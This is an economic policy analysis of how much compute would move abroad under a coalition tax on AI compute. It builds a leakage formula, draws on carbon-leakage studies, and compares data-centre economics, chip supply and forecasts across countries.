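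The same steps work for any values. If the price rises by p per cent, world demand falls by ep per cent. Outside sites expand by hp per cent, but they hold only 1 − s of the world's compute, so they add (1 − s)hp per cent of the world total. The coalition's cut equals the compute that users give up plus the compute they now get from outsiders:

coalition's cut = ep + (1 − s)hp

Leakage is the outsiders' gain divided by the coalition's cut. The price rise appears in every term, so it cancels:

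L = (1 − s)h / (e + (1 − s)h)

The share of the cut that leaks doesn't depend on the tax rate or on how responsive the coalition's own sites are. Those two factors determine the size of the cut. If the coalition's sites also have an elasticity of 1, they cut 64 of their 720 units when they receive about 9% less per unit. Users pay 5% more, so the tax in the example is about 14% of the price. A smaller tax would cause a smaller cut, but 22% of that cut would still leak. This holds only for modest taxes, because a very large one would change the shares that the calculation starts from.

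Doubling both elasticities leaves leakage unchanged. Estimating leakage therefore requires only their ratio, h/e, which is easier to judge than either elasticity alone.

### From a leakage target to a coverage target

To find the coverage that holds leakage to a target L*, solve the formula for s:

s = 1 − eL* / (h(1 − L*))

With both elasticities at 1 and a target of 10%, the last term is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, so the coalition needs to cover 89% of world compute. The table keeps e at 1 and varies h. These elasticities are illustrative and do not come from data on the compute market.

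| Coalition | Coverage by site | Leakage if h = 0.25 | Leakage if h = 1 | Leakage if h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | 7% | 22% | 46% |
| United States and its allies | 81% | 5% | 16% | 36% |
| United States and China | 82% | 4% | 15% | 35% |
| Every country except China | 90% | 2% | 9% | 23% |
| Every country except the United States | 28% | 15% | 42% | 68% |
| *Coverage needed for 10% leakage* | | *56%* | *89%* | *96%* |

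The United States alone easily meets the 10% target if h is 0.25, but no coalition in the table meets it if h is 3. A claim that a given level of coverage is enough therefore means little without an estimate of outside supply.

To keep leakage to 10% or less, the ratio of outside supply elasticity to demand elasticity (h/e) can be at most 0.40 for the United States alone, 0.58 for the United States and its allies, 0.62 for the United States and China, and 1.11 for every country except China. Anyone who thinks that outside supply responds to price at least as strongly as demand does can conclude that the first three coalitions would exceed 10% leakage, without knowing either elasticity precisely.

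h also depends on which countries are outside the coalition. A joint tax by the United States and China would leave out the Gulf hubs, Malaysia and France, which all want more data centres and can buy American chips, subject to licences in some cases. A tax by every country except China would leave out a country that has trouble getting the best chips. If h were 3 for the first group of outsiders and 0.25 for China, leakage would be 35% for the first tax and 2% for the second. Most of that gap comes from the outsiders' ability to expand, and much less from the difference between 82% and 90% coverage.

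Counting only training compute doesn't necessarily lower leakage either. The American share of frontier training capacity is about 85%, which would reduce leakage from 22% to 13% if both elasticities stayed at 1. But outsiders can probably expand their training capacity more easily than their total compute, because they can switch chips from answering queries to training. If that doubled h to 2, leakage would be 23%, slightly more than in the broad count.

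### How much leakage a coalition can accept

The higher the leakage, the more a coalition has to cut to achieve a given worldwide reduction. To lower the world total by 100 units, it has to cut 111 units of its own at 10% leakage, 128 at 22% and 172 at 42%. A government might accept the extra cuts if the harm avoided is large enough.

The calculation could stop there for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. But compute may become riskier when it moves to a country with weaker supervision. If each unit abroad carries w times the risk of a unit inside the coalition, the tax removes 1 − wL units of risk for every unit the coalition cuts. At 22% leakage, 44% of the benefit is lost if w is 2, and the tax increases total risk if w is above 4.6. At 42% leakage, the tax increases total risk if w is above 2.4.

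A coalition that wants to keep 80% of the benefit can accept 20% leakage if it thinks compute abroad is no riskier than its own. With both elasticities at 1, that requires 75% coverage, slightly more than the United States has. If the coalition thinks compute abroad is twice as risky, it can accept only 10% leakage, which requires 89% coverage.

### When chip factories can't adjust

The formula assumes that if the coalition buys fewer chips, manufacturers make fewer. But *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a market where manufacturers can't meet demand. TSMC needs two to four years to build a new factory. Its lines for the most advanced AI chips have run near or above planned capacity since late 2025, and its chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. Memory, which every AI chip needs,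 is also short. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, thinks that shortage could last until 2030.

In such a market, a chip that one buyer gives up goes to the next in the queue. CNAS gives an example from March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. A coalition tax would push chips the other way, to buyers outside the coalition. If it drove out 50 units of compute and the factories kept making the same number of chips, outsiders would end up with all 50, and leakage would be 100% whether the coalition covered 28% of the world or 90%.

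The elasticity h in the formula measures how readily untaxed sites can take in more chips, while CNAS describes how readily factories can make them. Slow construction abroad reduces leakage, but slow chip production increases it. It would therefore be a serious mistake to enter a low h because chip supply is inelastic and conclude that leakage is small.

Most real cases will fall between fixed and fully flexible output, and one more elasticity can represent them. Let g be the percentage by which world chip output changes when chip prices change by an amount worth 1% of the price of compute. When the coalition cuts its purchases, users pay more for compute and chips become cheaper. Untaxed sites gain from both changes, so h now has to measure their response to the gap between the price of compute and the cost of chips. Leakage becomes:

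L = (1 − s)hk / (1 + (1 − s)hk), where k = 1/e + 1/g

If factories adjust freely, g is very large, 1/g disappears and the original formula returns. If output is fixed, g is zero and leakage is 100%. For the United States alone, with e and h still at 1:

| Response of chip output | Leakage at 72% coverage | Coverage needed for 10% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Fully flexible | 22% | 89% |
| g = 1 | 36% | 94% |
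| g = 0.25 | 58% | 98% |
| Fixed | 100% | Every country |

Fossil fuels are a close parallel. When a coalition burns less oil and coal, fuel becomes cheaper and other countries burn more. Böhringer and Rosendahl show in a theoretical paper that this kind of leakage shrinks as fuel supply becomes more elastic, and g behaves the same way for chips. They find that leakage through lost competitiveness, where production moves abroad, instead grows as supply becomes more elastic. One reason could be that factories abroad need extra fuel, and scarce fuel limits them. Scarcity would limit data centres abroad much less, because the coalition's sites stop buying at least as many chips as the foreign sites take.

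The output of AI chips is probably not completely fixed even now. Chips for phones and personal computers are made in the same factories, and CNAS reports that analysts expect memory shortages and higher prices to shrink the phone market by 13% and the personal computer market by 11% in 2026. If AI companies bid less, phone makers would take back some of the capacity, and the world would have fewer AI chips. Long-term supply contracts would slow this shift.

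A modest tax might also leave the amount of compute in the coalition unchanged for a while. If foreign sites had no room for more chips, the coalition's owners would keep theirs running, and the tax would mostly reduce what they were willing to pay Nvidia for new ones. The tax would then raise money without reducing risk, and leakage would be undefined because it is measured as a share of the coalition's cut in compute, which would be zero.

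Over several years, manufacturers can respond by building fewer factories. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and CNAS attributes much of the current shortage to that caution. A tax announced in 2027 could therefore reduce chip output around 2030. Leakage might start close to 100% and fall as investment adjusted, unless outsiders had built many more sites by then.

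The remaining assumptions matter less, or the direction of their effect is easier to predict. Some customers do care where their chips are, because of data laws or network delays, and can't switch from taxed sites to untaxed ones, which lowers leakage. The assumption of many competing sellers is also doubtful because five companies own most of the chips, and large owners may not respond to a tax as small ones would.

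### What carbon models find about coalition size

Carbon pricing is the best-studied case of a tax that covers only part of the world. *Cost-effective unilateral climate policy design* (Böhringer, Fischer and Rosendahl, 2011) simulates a carbon tax applied by progressively larger groups of countries. Its model of world trade and energy use is based on 2004 data. The group begins with the EU and adds the United States, then the other industrialised countries, then Brazil, South Africa, India and China, and finally the rest of the world. Each group has to cut its emissions by a fifth, plus enough to offset leakage.

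Leakage fell each time the group grew. But it was 27% when the EU acted alone and 10% when the United States did, so part of the fall from the first group to the second came from adding a country with low leakage. To check for this, Böhringer and colleagues took a weighted average of the two separate rates, which was 17%. Leakage under a joint tax was significantly lower than that, so the group's larger size also reduced leakage.

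They also compared how far emissions rose in the remaining countries with how far they fell in member countries. The gap widened as the coalition grew, mainly because fuel became cheaper for outsiders, and they warn that this could make a coalition hard to enlarge beyond some point. The basic compute formula gives a similar result. If all elasticities are 1, including that of the coalition's own sites, a 10% tax raises the world price of compute by 3.6% at 72% coverage and by 4.5% at 90%. Total leakage is lower at 90%, but each country still outside has more to gain by staying out.

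Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. When the coalition did nothing to prevent leakage, it typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. They then estimated how each study's assumptions affected its result. Enlarging the coalition from Europe (15% of world emissions) to China and the industrialised countries other than Russia (71%) lowered leakage by about seven percentage points. For a 20% cut in emissions, they predict leakage of 17% for Europe and 10% for the larger group, though the 95% interval for the larger group runs from −3% to 22%.

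The compute formula matches these results if h/e is 0.24 for 17% leakage at 15% coverage, and 0.38 for 10% leakage at 71% coverage. So the carbon models behave roughly as if outside supply responded a quarter to two-fifths as strongly as demand. Using carbon's 14% for a compute tax means making the same assumption about compute. That assumption may be reasonable for steelworks, but it needs separate evidence for data centres.

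The newest review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found higher leakage and a stronger effect of coalition size. It combined 25 modelling studies of systems in which companies trade emission permits. Estimates ran from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Covering another ten percentage points of world emissions reduced leakage by almost five points, more than three times the effect that Branger and Quirion found. Extending that trend to 72% coverage would give zero or negative leakage, so it can't be used for coalitions that large.

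The two reviews also disagree about models that simulate the whole economy, which produce leakage about six percentage points higher than other models in the earlier review and 17 points lower in the later one. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the narrower models in their sample cover electricity or heavily polluting industries, where leakage is high. A compute tax would also fall on a single mobile industry, so the narrower models may be the better guide. Both reviews support the view that larger coalitions leak less, but they give no dependable figure for how much less.

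Carbon research also shows that adding the right member can reduce leakage more than adding many. Paroussos and colleagues, whose model Chen and colleagues discuss, found that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's effort. China had a huge market and a lot of energy-intensive industry. For compute, the equivalent of China would be whichever untaxed country could add data centres fastest, even if it hosts few today.

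### Taxing what comes back across the border

A coalition can also reduce leakage without adding members. Under a border carbon adjustment, steel importers pay the same carbon price as domestic steelmakers. Branger and Quirion find that such adjustments lower modelled leakage by about six percentage points. The benefit shrinks as the coalition grows. In the simulations by Böhringer and colleagues, a full adjustment, which also refunds the carbon price on exports, saved the world $12 billion when only the EU taxed carbon, and about a third of that when all industrialised countries did.

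The nearest equivalent for compute is the withholding tax that Senate Democrats' staff suggested for satellites, extended to the rent that coalition customers pay to untaxed data centres. It would not reach a model that a company trains in Malaysia for customers in India. It also would not stop a developer from training a model abroad and releasing it free to everyone, including users in the coalition, whereas steel has to cross the border, where customs officers can weigh it.

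### What happened under real carbon prices

Models predict leakage, but Branger and Quirion wrote in 2013 that studies of actual carbon prices had found no evidence of it. More than a decade later, Chen and colleagues found no significant effect on trade in goods, based on 13 estimates from three studies.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the evidence comes from the first three phases of the EU's trading system, when governments gave vulnerable industries large numbers of free permits. Those industries had less reason to leave because they paid for little of their pollution. A risk tax without exemptions would give developers a stronger reason to leave.

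Chen and colleagues did, however, find significant leakage of investment. Companies in Europe and China placed more subsidiaries in areas without carbon trading, and the effect was stronger in industries that could move easily or had less fixed capital. It appeared in China's pilot systems even though their average price was only about $5 a tonne. Subsidiary counts don't measure how much production moved, so these studies can't provide a value for h. But they suggest that companies may put their next site elsewhere long before they close an existing one.

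Electricity may be the closest comparison for rented compute. It reaches the customer over a wire, one unit is as good as another, and plants with spare capacity can supply more immediately. California and a group of northeastern states priced power-plant emissions while many of their neighbours did not. Caron and colleagues (cited by Chen and colleagues) used a model to estimate leakage from California's system at 45%. In actual generation data, coal plants outside the regulated states increased their output by a small but statistically significant amount. The average increase at gas and other plants was larger, but the estimates varied too much to be sure of it.

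Studies of electricity should therefore be a better guide to leakage from a tax on using chips, and studies of investment a better guide to leakage from a tax on owning them. The evidence for little or no leakage comes mainly from trade in manufactured goods, which compute resembles least.

### Participation thresholds in treaties

Several environmental treaties take effect only once enough countries have joined, and a compute tax might borrow their thresholds. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Paris Agreement of 2015 needed 55 countries with 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The Ballast Water Convention of 2004, which makes ships treat the water they carry for balance to avoid spreading invasive species, needed 30 countries with 35% of the world's merchant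 tonnage.

These levels of coverage would allow a lot of leakage. With both elasticities at 1, the formula gives 31% leakage at 55% coverage and 39% at 35% coverage. Coverage of 55% would hold leakage to 10% only if h/e were below 0.25.

The treaties' design suggests that their thresholds had a purpose other than limiting leakage. Kyoto's 55% was a share of a total that excluded developing countries, although they had no binding targets and were the obvious places for polluting industry to go. Under Paris, each country sets its own target, so a country can count towards the 55% without pricing emissions. A leakage threshold would need to measure how much of the world faces a comparable charge, and neither percentage does this.

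The thresholds make more sense as reassurance, because a government that ratifies early knows the treaty won't bind it until enough others have joined. They also give large countries a great deal of power. The United States accounted for about 36% of the emissions in Kyoto's total and Russia for about 17%. Once the United States had refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, and it did not do so until 2005.

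To limit avoidance, the Ballast Water Convention has a separate rule that members must treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than their own when those ships enter members' ports. A shipowner who registers a vessel in a non-member country still has to meet the standard to trade with members, so the convention can work with much less than full coverage. A compute coalition could try something similar by charging companies for access to its market if they trained their models on untaxed chips. That would make untaxed sites less attractive and lower h while leaving s unchanged. But the charge would be harder to enforce, because port inspectors can examine a ship's tanks, while a finished model carries no reliable record of where it was trained.

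If a compute treaty copied the 55% threshold, the United States could meet it alone and no coalition could meet it without the United States, so Washington would have a veto. Japan would still not know whether South Korea would join, and requiring a minimum number of members would help with that. American developers are more likely to worry about Chinese competitors. A threshold could reassure them only if it counted compute by developer and was above 86%, the most that a coalition without China could reach.

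## Checking how fast compute could move or grow outside a coalition

A 10% tax on the receipts of American data centres would cost the owner of a new one about as much as opening it three years late. Sites in several other countries would then be worth more than American ones. But a large site there typically takes about two to three years to open, so little compute could move at first. Later it could move quickly, because chips sold in the previous twelve months make up about 60% of the world's stock.

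### What a data centre is worth in ten countries

For a June 2026 Carnegie report, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model that values the same data centre in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The model leaves out China, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, which limits its use for estimating leakage.

The hypothetical data centre draws 100 megawatts, runs Nvidia's GB200 chips and belongs to a hyperscaler that pays for it from its own cash. The model takes twelve years of revenue, subtracts the costs of building, chips, power, staff and taxes, and adds an estimate of what the business is still worth at the end. It discounts future money by about 6% a year after inflation. It averages over two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs gas turbines on site until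 the connection is ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the result the site's life-cycle value, which is about $10 billion for an American site.

| Change at an American site | Loss, $ million | Share of life-cycle value |
|---|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 | 9% |
| Opening one year late | 543 | 5.5% |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 | 4.5% |
| Typical state tax incentives end | 338 | 3.4% |
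| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 | 1.7% |

Delay costs so much because a full site can earn nearly $200 million a month while its chips are new. Land and wages matter less, since computing equipment makes up 70–80% of the initial cost and sells for similar prices everywhere.

The United Arab Emirates ranks first, with a site there valued 3.5% higher than one in the United States. A site takes about 22 months to open in the Emirates and 24 in the United States. In the same model, a three-month delay lowers a site's value by 1.8%, so the two-month difference explains at most half of the Emirati lead. Taxes probably explain some of the rest.

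The model assumes equal revenue everywhere, which is a serious weakness. Cloud prices in most of the ten countries were within 10% of one another in January 2026, but South Korean prices were 23% higher. Since 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, ordinary price differences could outweigh the Emirates' lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates of construction times outside the United States, because they found few comparable projects there.

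A high value in the model doesn't guarantee that a country will build much compute. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, yet the Gulf hosts only about 1% of the world's compute. The model suggests where a company would like to put its next site, but it doesn't show how many sites a country has the power, workers and chip licences to support.

### What a tax on receipts would cost a site

The model's revenue figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a tax on gross receipts, which the model doesn't include. If 5% more revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, each 1% of revenue is worth 1.7% of the site's value. A 10% tax on gross receipts, the rate in Senator Gallego's proposal, would then lower the value by about 17%, or $1.7 billion. That is about three times the cost of a one-year delay.

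A 3% tax, which fits Senator Wyden's "low single-digit rate", would cost about 5%, nearly as much as a one-year delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that such a delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. Even a low rate could therefore change which country looks best in such a comparison.

The calculation assumes that effects are linear, so that losing 10% of revenue lowers a site's value by twice as much as gaining 5% raises it. It also assumes that the tax lasts as long as the data centre and that the operator can't pass any of it on to customers. If customers bore half of a 10% tax, the operator would lose 8.5% of the site's value instead of 17%.

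But passing the tax on to customers may do little to keep the next site in the United States. If American operators can charge more because the world price of compute has risen, a Finnish operator can too, without paying the tax. The gap between the two sites stays at roughly 17%. It narrows only if customers will pay extra for chips in the United States, for example because of data laws.

A 10% tax could outweigh the disadvantages of building in Britain instead of the United States. A British site takes 34 months to open, ten more than an American one, and that delay would cost about $480 million at the model's rates. Industrial electricity is about three times as expensive in Britain, which would add $880 million. The total, about $1.4 billion, is less than the $1.7 billion tax. With a 3% tax, the American site would stay well ahead. This comparison ignores other differences in taxes and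 construction costs.

### What holds compute in place

Chips that are already running would mostly stay where they are. In the United States, electricity generally costs an AI data centre less than 10% of its revenue. An owner who has already bought the chips can pay another 10% in tax and still earn far more by running them than by switching them off. Moving them abroad would require a building with spare power, which is scarce. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is power rather than a surplus of chips.

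Chips on order are easier to redirect, because they usually arrive near the end of construction. The owner still needs somewhere to install them, and opening a new site takes from 22 months in the Emirates to 42 in Germany, with South Korea at 40. These times start when a project has its permits and a power plan, so they leave out the search for land. Reaching full capacity takes about another year. If a company got approval for an Emirati site on 1 January 2028, its first chips would start running in November 2029 and the last ones about a year later. A German site approved on the same day would open in July 2031.

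Much of the wait is for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in Britain, compared with less than three in Malaysia. On-site gas turbines can save a year or more, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, says it is sold out through 2028.

Export licensing holds back some sites that have electricity. For example, the US government could refuse to license chips for a Malaysian site that existed mainly to avoid an American tax. A coalition without the United States would have no comparable control over most of the world's AI chips.

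### Turning an elasticity into gigawatts

The leakage estimates depend heavily on h, the percentage by which untaxed sites expand when the price of compute rises by 1%. Converting h into power makes it easier to judge.

The middle of the expected range for the world stock at the end of 2026 is 50 million H100e. The United States hosts 72% of it, which leaves 14 million elsewhere. If all the elasticities are 1, a 10% American tax raises the world price of compute by 3.6%, and untaxed sites expand their stock by 3.6%, or 0.5 million H100e. That expansion needs about 0.4 gigawatts if the chips are GB200s. The table gives the results for other values of h.

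| h | Rise in world price of compute | Extra compute abroad, million H100e | Extra power abroad, gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0% | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Even the figure in the last row is small compared with existing plans. Europe 2031 lists announced projects totalling almost 24 gigawatts in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It also forecasts that European capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. One extra gigawatt would add about 2% to all that construction, so an h of 3 looks physically possible over four or five years.

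The extra gigawatt looks much less likely in the first year, because it would have to come on top of what companies were already building, and a site approved after the tax began would not yet be open. Adding the 0.1 gigawatts in the first row is easier, because operators could fill spare space in existing buildings.

A reasonable choice for h is about 0.25 for the first two years and between 1 and 3 from the third, if the Gulf hubs, Malaysia and India are outside the coalition. If only the United States taxes and chip output is flexible, leakage would start near 7% and rise to between 22% and 46%. Leakage would be higher from the start if chip factories can't adjust their output. These values are judgements. A larger tax or a larger world stock would require more gigawatts for the same h.

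### An industry estimate of lost American building

*Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimates how American data-centre construction would respond to a 25% tariff on imported chips and servers. CCIA is a trade body for technology companies and opposes the tariff. Computing equipment makes up 78% of data-centre spending and the United States imports about 80% of it, so CCIA estimates that the tariff would raise total costs by 15.6% (78% × 80% × 25%).

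CCIA concludes that companies would relocate, cancel or delay beyond 2030 about 20% of the data-centre building planned in the United States for 2026–2030, worth about $450 billion. It divides the market into three groups. Hyperscalers that pay from their own cash have 60% of planned building and would lose 10% of it. Specialised developers that rely on debt have 30% and would lose 40%. The remaining companies have 10% and would lose 20%:

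0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 20%

Only construction that moves abroad counts as leakage, and CCIA doesn't say how much of the 20% that is. Leakage would be 25% if a quarter of the lost construction moved abroad and companies cancelled the rest, and 100% if all of it moved. A delayed project lowers the American total for a few years without adding anything abroad.

The loss rates for the three groups also have no source. For debt-financed developers, CCIA argues that a 15.6% cost increase would use up roughly all of the 11–19% annual return that shareholders expect. This argument compares a one-off cost with a yearly return. A project that costs $100 and pays $15 a year returns 15%, and if it costs $115.60 it still returns 13%. Debt makes the fall steeper for shareholders, but that doesn't mean developers would drop 40% of their projects. If they dropped 20%, the total would fall from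 20% to 14%.

The Carnegie model suggests a mild effect on hyperscalers. Scaling its server tariff up to 25%, and assuming buyers bear all of it, gives a loss of about $360 million per site, or 3.6% of life-cycle value. That is less than the cost of a one-year delay, and companies have kept building despite delays. CCIA itself cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the American data centres planned for 2026 were running late because of equipment shortages.

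### How quickly coverage can change

The 2.5-fold yearly growth in new compute since 2024 is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. If growth continues at 2.5-fold, today's chips will make up only 40% of the stock in a year, and a coalition's coverage will then be:

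coverage in a year = 0.4 × coverage now + 0.6 × coalition's share of new chips

The table applies this to the United States, which starts at 72%. The last column shows what happens if the stock grows only 1.25-fold a year, so that new chips make up 20% of it. All the figures ignore retired chips.

| American share of new chips | Coverage after one year | Coverage after two years | Coverage after one year with slow growth |
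|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 62% | 66% | 64% | 70% |
| 50% | 59% | 54% | 68% |

If half of all new chips went abroad, American coverage would fall by 13 percentage points in a year, even if no chips left the country. An estimate made now will also quickly become outdated, because today's chips will make up only 16% of the stock in two years (0.4²). The coverage of a tax that starts in late 2028 therefore depends mostly on chips that nobody has installed yet.

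One company's decisions can involve a noticeable share of compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts third-quarter 2026 shipments of Google's chips from its supplier Broadcom at two million H100e. That is 3–5% of the stock expected at the end of the year and several times what the Gulf hosts.

### The Gulf after the Iran war

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates were together aiming for 8–10 gigawatts of AI capacity, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Saudi company Humain alone is aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, the Middle East Institute reports. By the upper estimate, the Gulf was running 0.5 million H100e in late 2025, which would need about 0.4 gigawatts, or 4–5% of the combined target.

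The largest project under construction is Stargate UAE, a campus for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a median forecast from Epoch AI that its first 1.4 gigawatts will be complete by January 2028. With GB200 chips, that capacity would hold about 1.7 million H100e. The world's stock could be around 125 million H100e by then, so the site would add a little over one percentage point to the Gulf's share.

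Those plans predate the war that the United States and Israel have fought with Iran since the end of February 2026. Iranian drones hit two Amazon cloud data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. The World Economic Forum (2026) calls this the first time anyone has targeted data centres in a war. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) notes that the damaged sites were not AI data centres, but Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, and it was still closed in late April despite a ceasefire, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026).

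Opinions differ on how much this will deter investors. The World Economic Forum expects a lasting slowdown, with money moving to safer countries. The Middle East Institute thinks Iran failed to scare investors away. CSIS gives evidence for both views. Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the region, while the investment company Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead.

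Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an Emirati site would be worth 1.7% less than an American one after a short war, with a six-month delay and moderate insurance costs, and 7.8% less after a prolonged war, with a one-year delay and higher costs. Dividing each gap by 1.7 gives the American tax on receipts that would make the Emirates competitive again, which is about 1% after the short war and about 4.6% after the prolonged one. A 10% tax would more than cancel the effect of either war.

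The prolonged scenario may understate the cost of insurance. It assumes a yearly premium of 1% of the cost of construction and equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also quote an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf had risen to $5 million, or 5%. If insurers kept charging that rate every year, few companies would build there for a small tax saving.

The Gulf's size also limits leakage. Epoch AI's war analysis doubts that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. Europe 2031 expects a world total of around 370 gigawatts by 2031, so the Gulf's full 8–10 gigawatts would be less than 3%. A 10% share would need 37 gigawatts. Running that all year would use electricity equal to about 40% of what the Gulf states generated in 2023.

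### China's own chips

China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips, so it can't add much compute if the price rises. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, compared with Nvidia's 23 million H100e. The shortage is mainly in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory from before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

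With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output would be about one million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply to Huawei would raise its output to about 11% of Nvidia's, but this would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers it implausible. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12–18 million H100e, still less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

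China's share of the world's compute should therefore fall unless China gets foreign chips. Huawei's chips make up only about 2% of the world's new compute in 2026. If they were China's only new supply, its share under the coverage formula would fall from 10% to about 5% in a year. Chips from other Chinese companies and from smugglers would make the fall smaller. The growth of Huawei's Horinger site also suggests a slow build-up. Epoch AI expects the site's compute to grow by about three-quarters between November 2026 and early 2028, much more slowly than the world's.

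American export policy could reverse this. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so that shipment would equal 5–8% of the stock expected at the end of 2026. When a coalition excludes China, h for Chinese sites depends more on US export licences and how well the United States enforces them than on anything Huawei can do.

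### India, Malaysia and Europe

India has announced one three-gigawatt site and two one-gigawatt sites, and it offers foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday would save a qualifying 100-megawatt site over half a billion dollars, about as much as a 3% American tax would cost. American companies would still owe US tax on their worldwide profits. Delay is a bigger problem for India, because connecting a large site to the grid takes about 39 months and land disputes can delay the transmission lines it depends on by years. If India could open sites one year sooner, it would rank second in the Carnegie model.

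Malaysia could probably respond faster. Its grid queue is shorter than those of most European countries, and DayOne's Nusajaya site was on course to grow by three-quarters between June and October 2026. Chip licences are the main restraint there. If Washington grants them freely, h should be higher for Malaysia than for India.

Europe has been even slower to build. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building its planned AI "gigafactories". That same month, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips, and by December it was running about 100,000 GB200s. A year after the submissions, nobody had started building a gigafactory. According to Epoch AI, the war raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%, which could make some planned sites there uneconomic while leaving American power costs almost unchanged.

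Private projects may still bring Europe a good deal of compute. Europe 2031 projects that Europe's share of the world total will rise from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall back to just over 5% in 2031 as other regions grow. It also describes a much more ambitious policy that would raise Europe's share to 15%, mostly because the American share would fall by nine percentage points. The world total would hardly change in that scenario, because Europe 2031 also treats chip output as nearly fixed.

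### Opposition to building in the United States

American coverage could also fall without a tax. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma proposed bills to block new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest of these efforts are unlikely to succeed. But the local ballot results of 2026 showed that opposition is growing.

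A local ban usually moves a project to another county or state, where a federal tax would still reach it. Developers have long chosen states that welcome them, which has kept average American construction times short. If enough places refused projects, the remaining ones would run out of grid capacity and companies would look abroad. A one-year delay costs a site about as much as a 3.2% tax on receipts, so widespread opposition could easily affect location more than Wyden's tax.

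If opposition lowered the American share of new chips from 72% to 62% for two years, coverage would fall to 64%. With all elasticities at 1, leakage from a later American tax would be 27% instead of 22%.

### Forecasts to 2030 and 2031

Published forecasts of the world's total AI compute differ widely. In an April 2025 paper, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts growth from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to 370 by 2031. In that forecast, yearly growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because the machines that print the most advanced chips are scarce. That implies about 300 gigawatts in 2030. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate of more than 100 gigawatts for 2030, which suggests a much slower build-up but doesn't rule out a faster one.

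The faster compute grows, the faster a coalition's share of it can change. If compute grows 2.2-fold in a year, new capacity makes up 55% of the total at the end of that year, compared with 20% if it grows 1.25-fold. New sites abroad would therefore take longer to erode the coverage of a tax that began in 2031 than of one that began in 2027.

Europe 2031 puts the US share of compute in 2031 at a bit less than 70%, China's at 15%, Europe's at about 5% and everyone else's at 11%. The American figure is what remains after the other three. The 11% amounts to about 41 gigawatts, but the large announced projects that support it add up to only 24, so the other 17 would have to come from smaller or unannounced sites. If those sites were never built and nobody else built in their place, the American share would be about 73%. If Europe also carried out the ambitious policy, it would be nearer 60%.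 An estimator projecting American coverage to 2030 could reasonably use a range of 60–75%.

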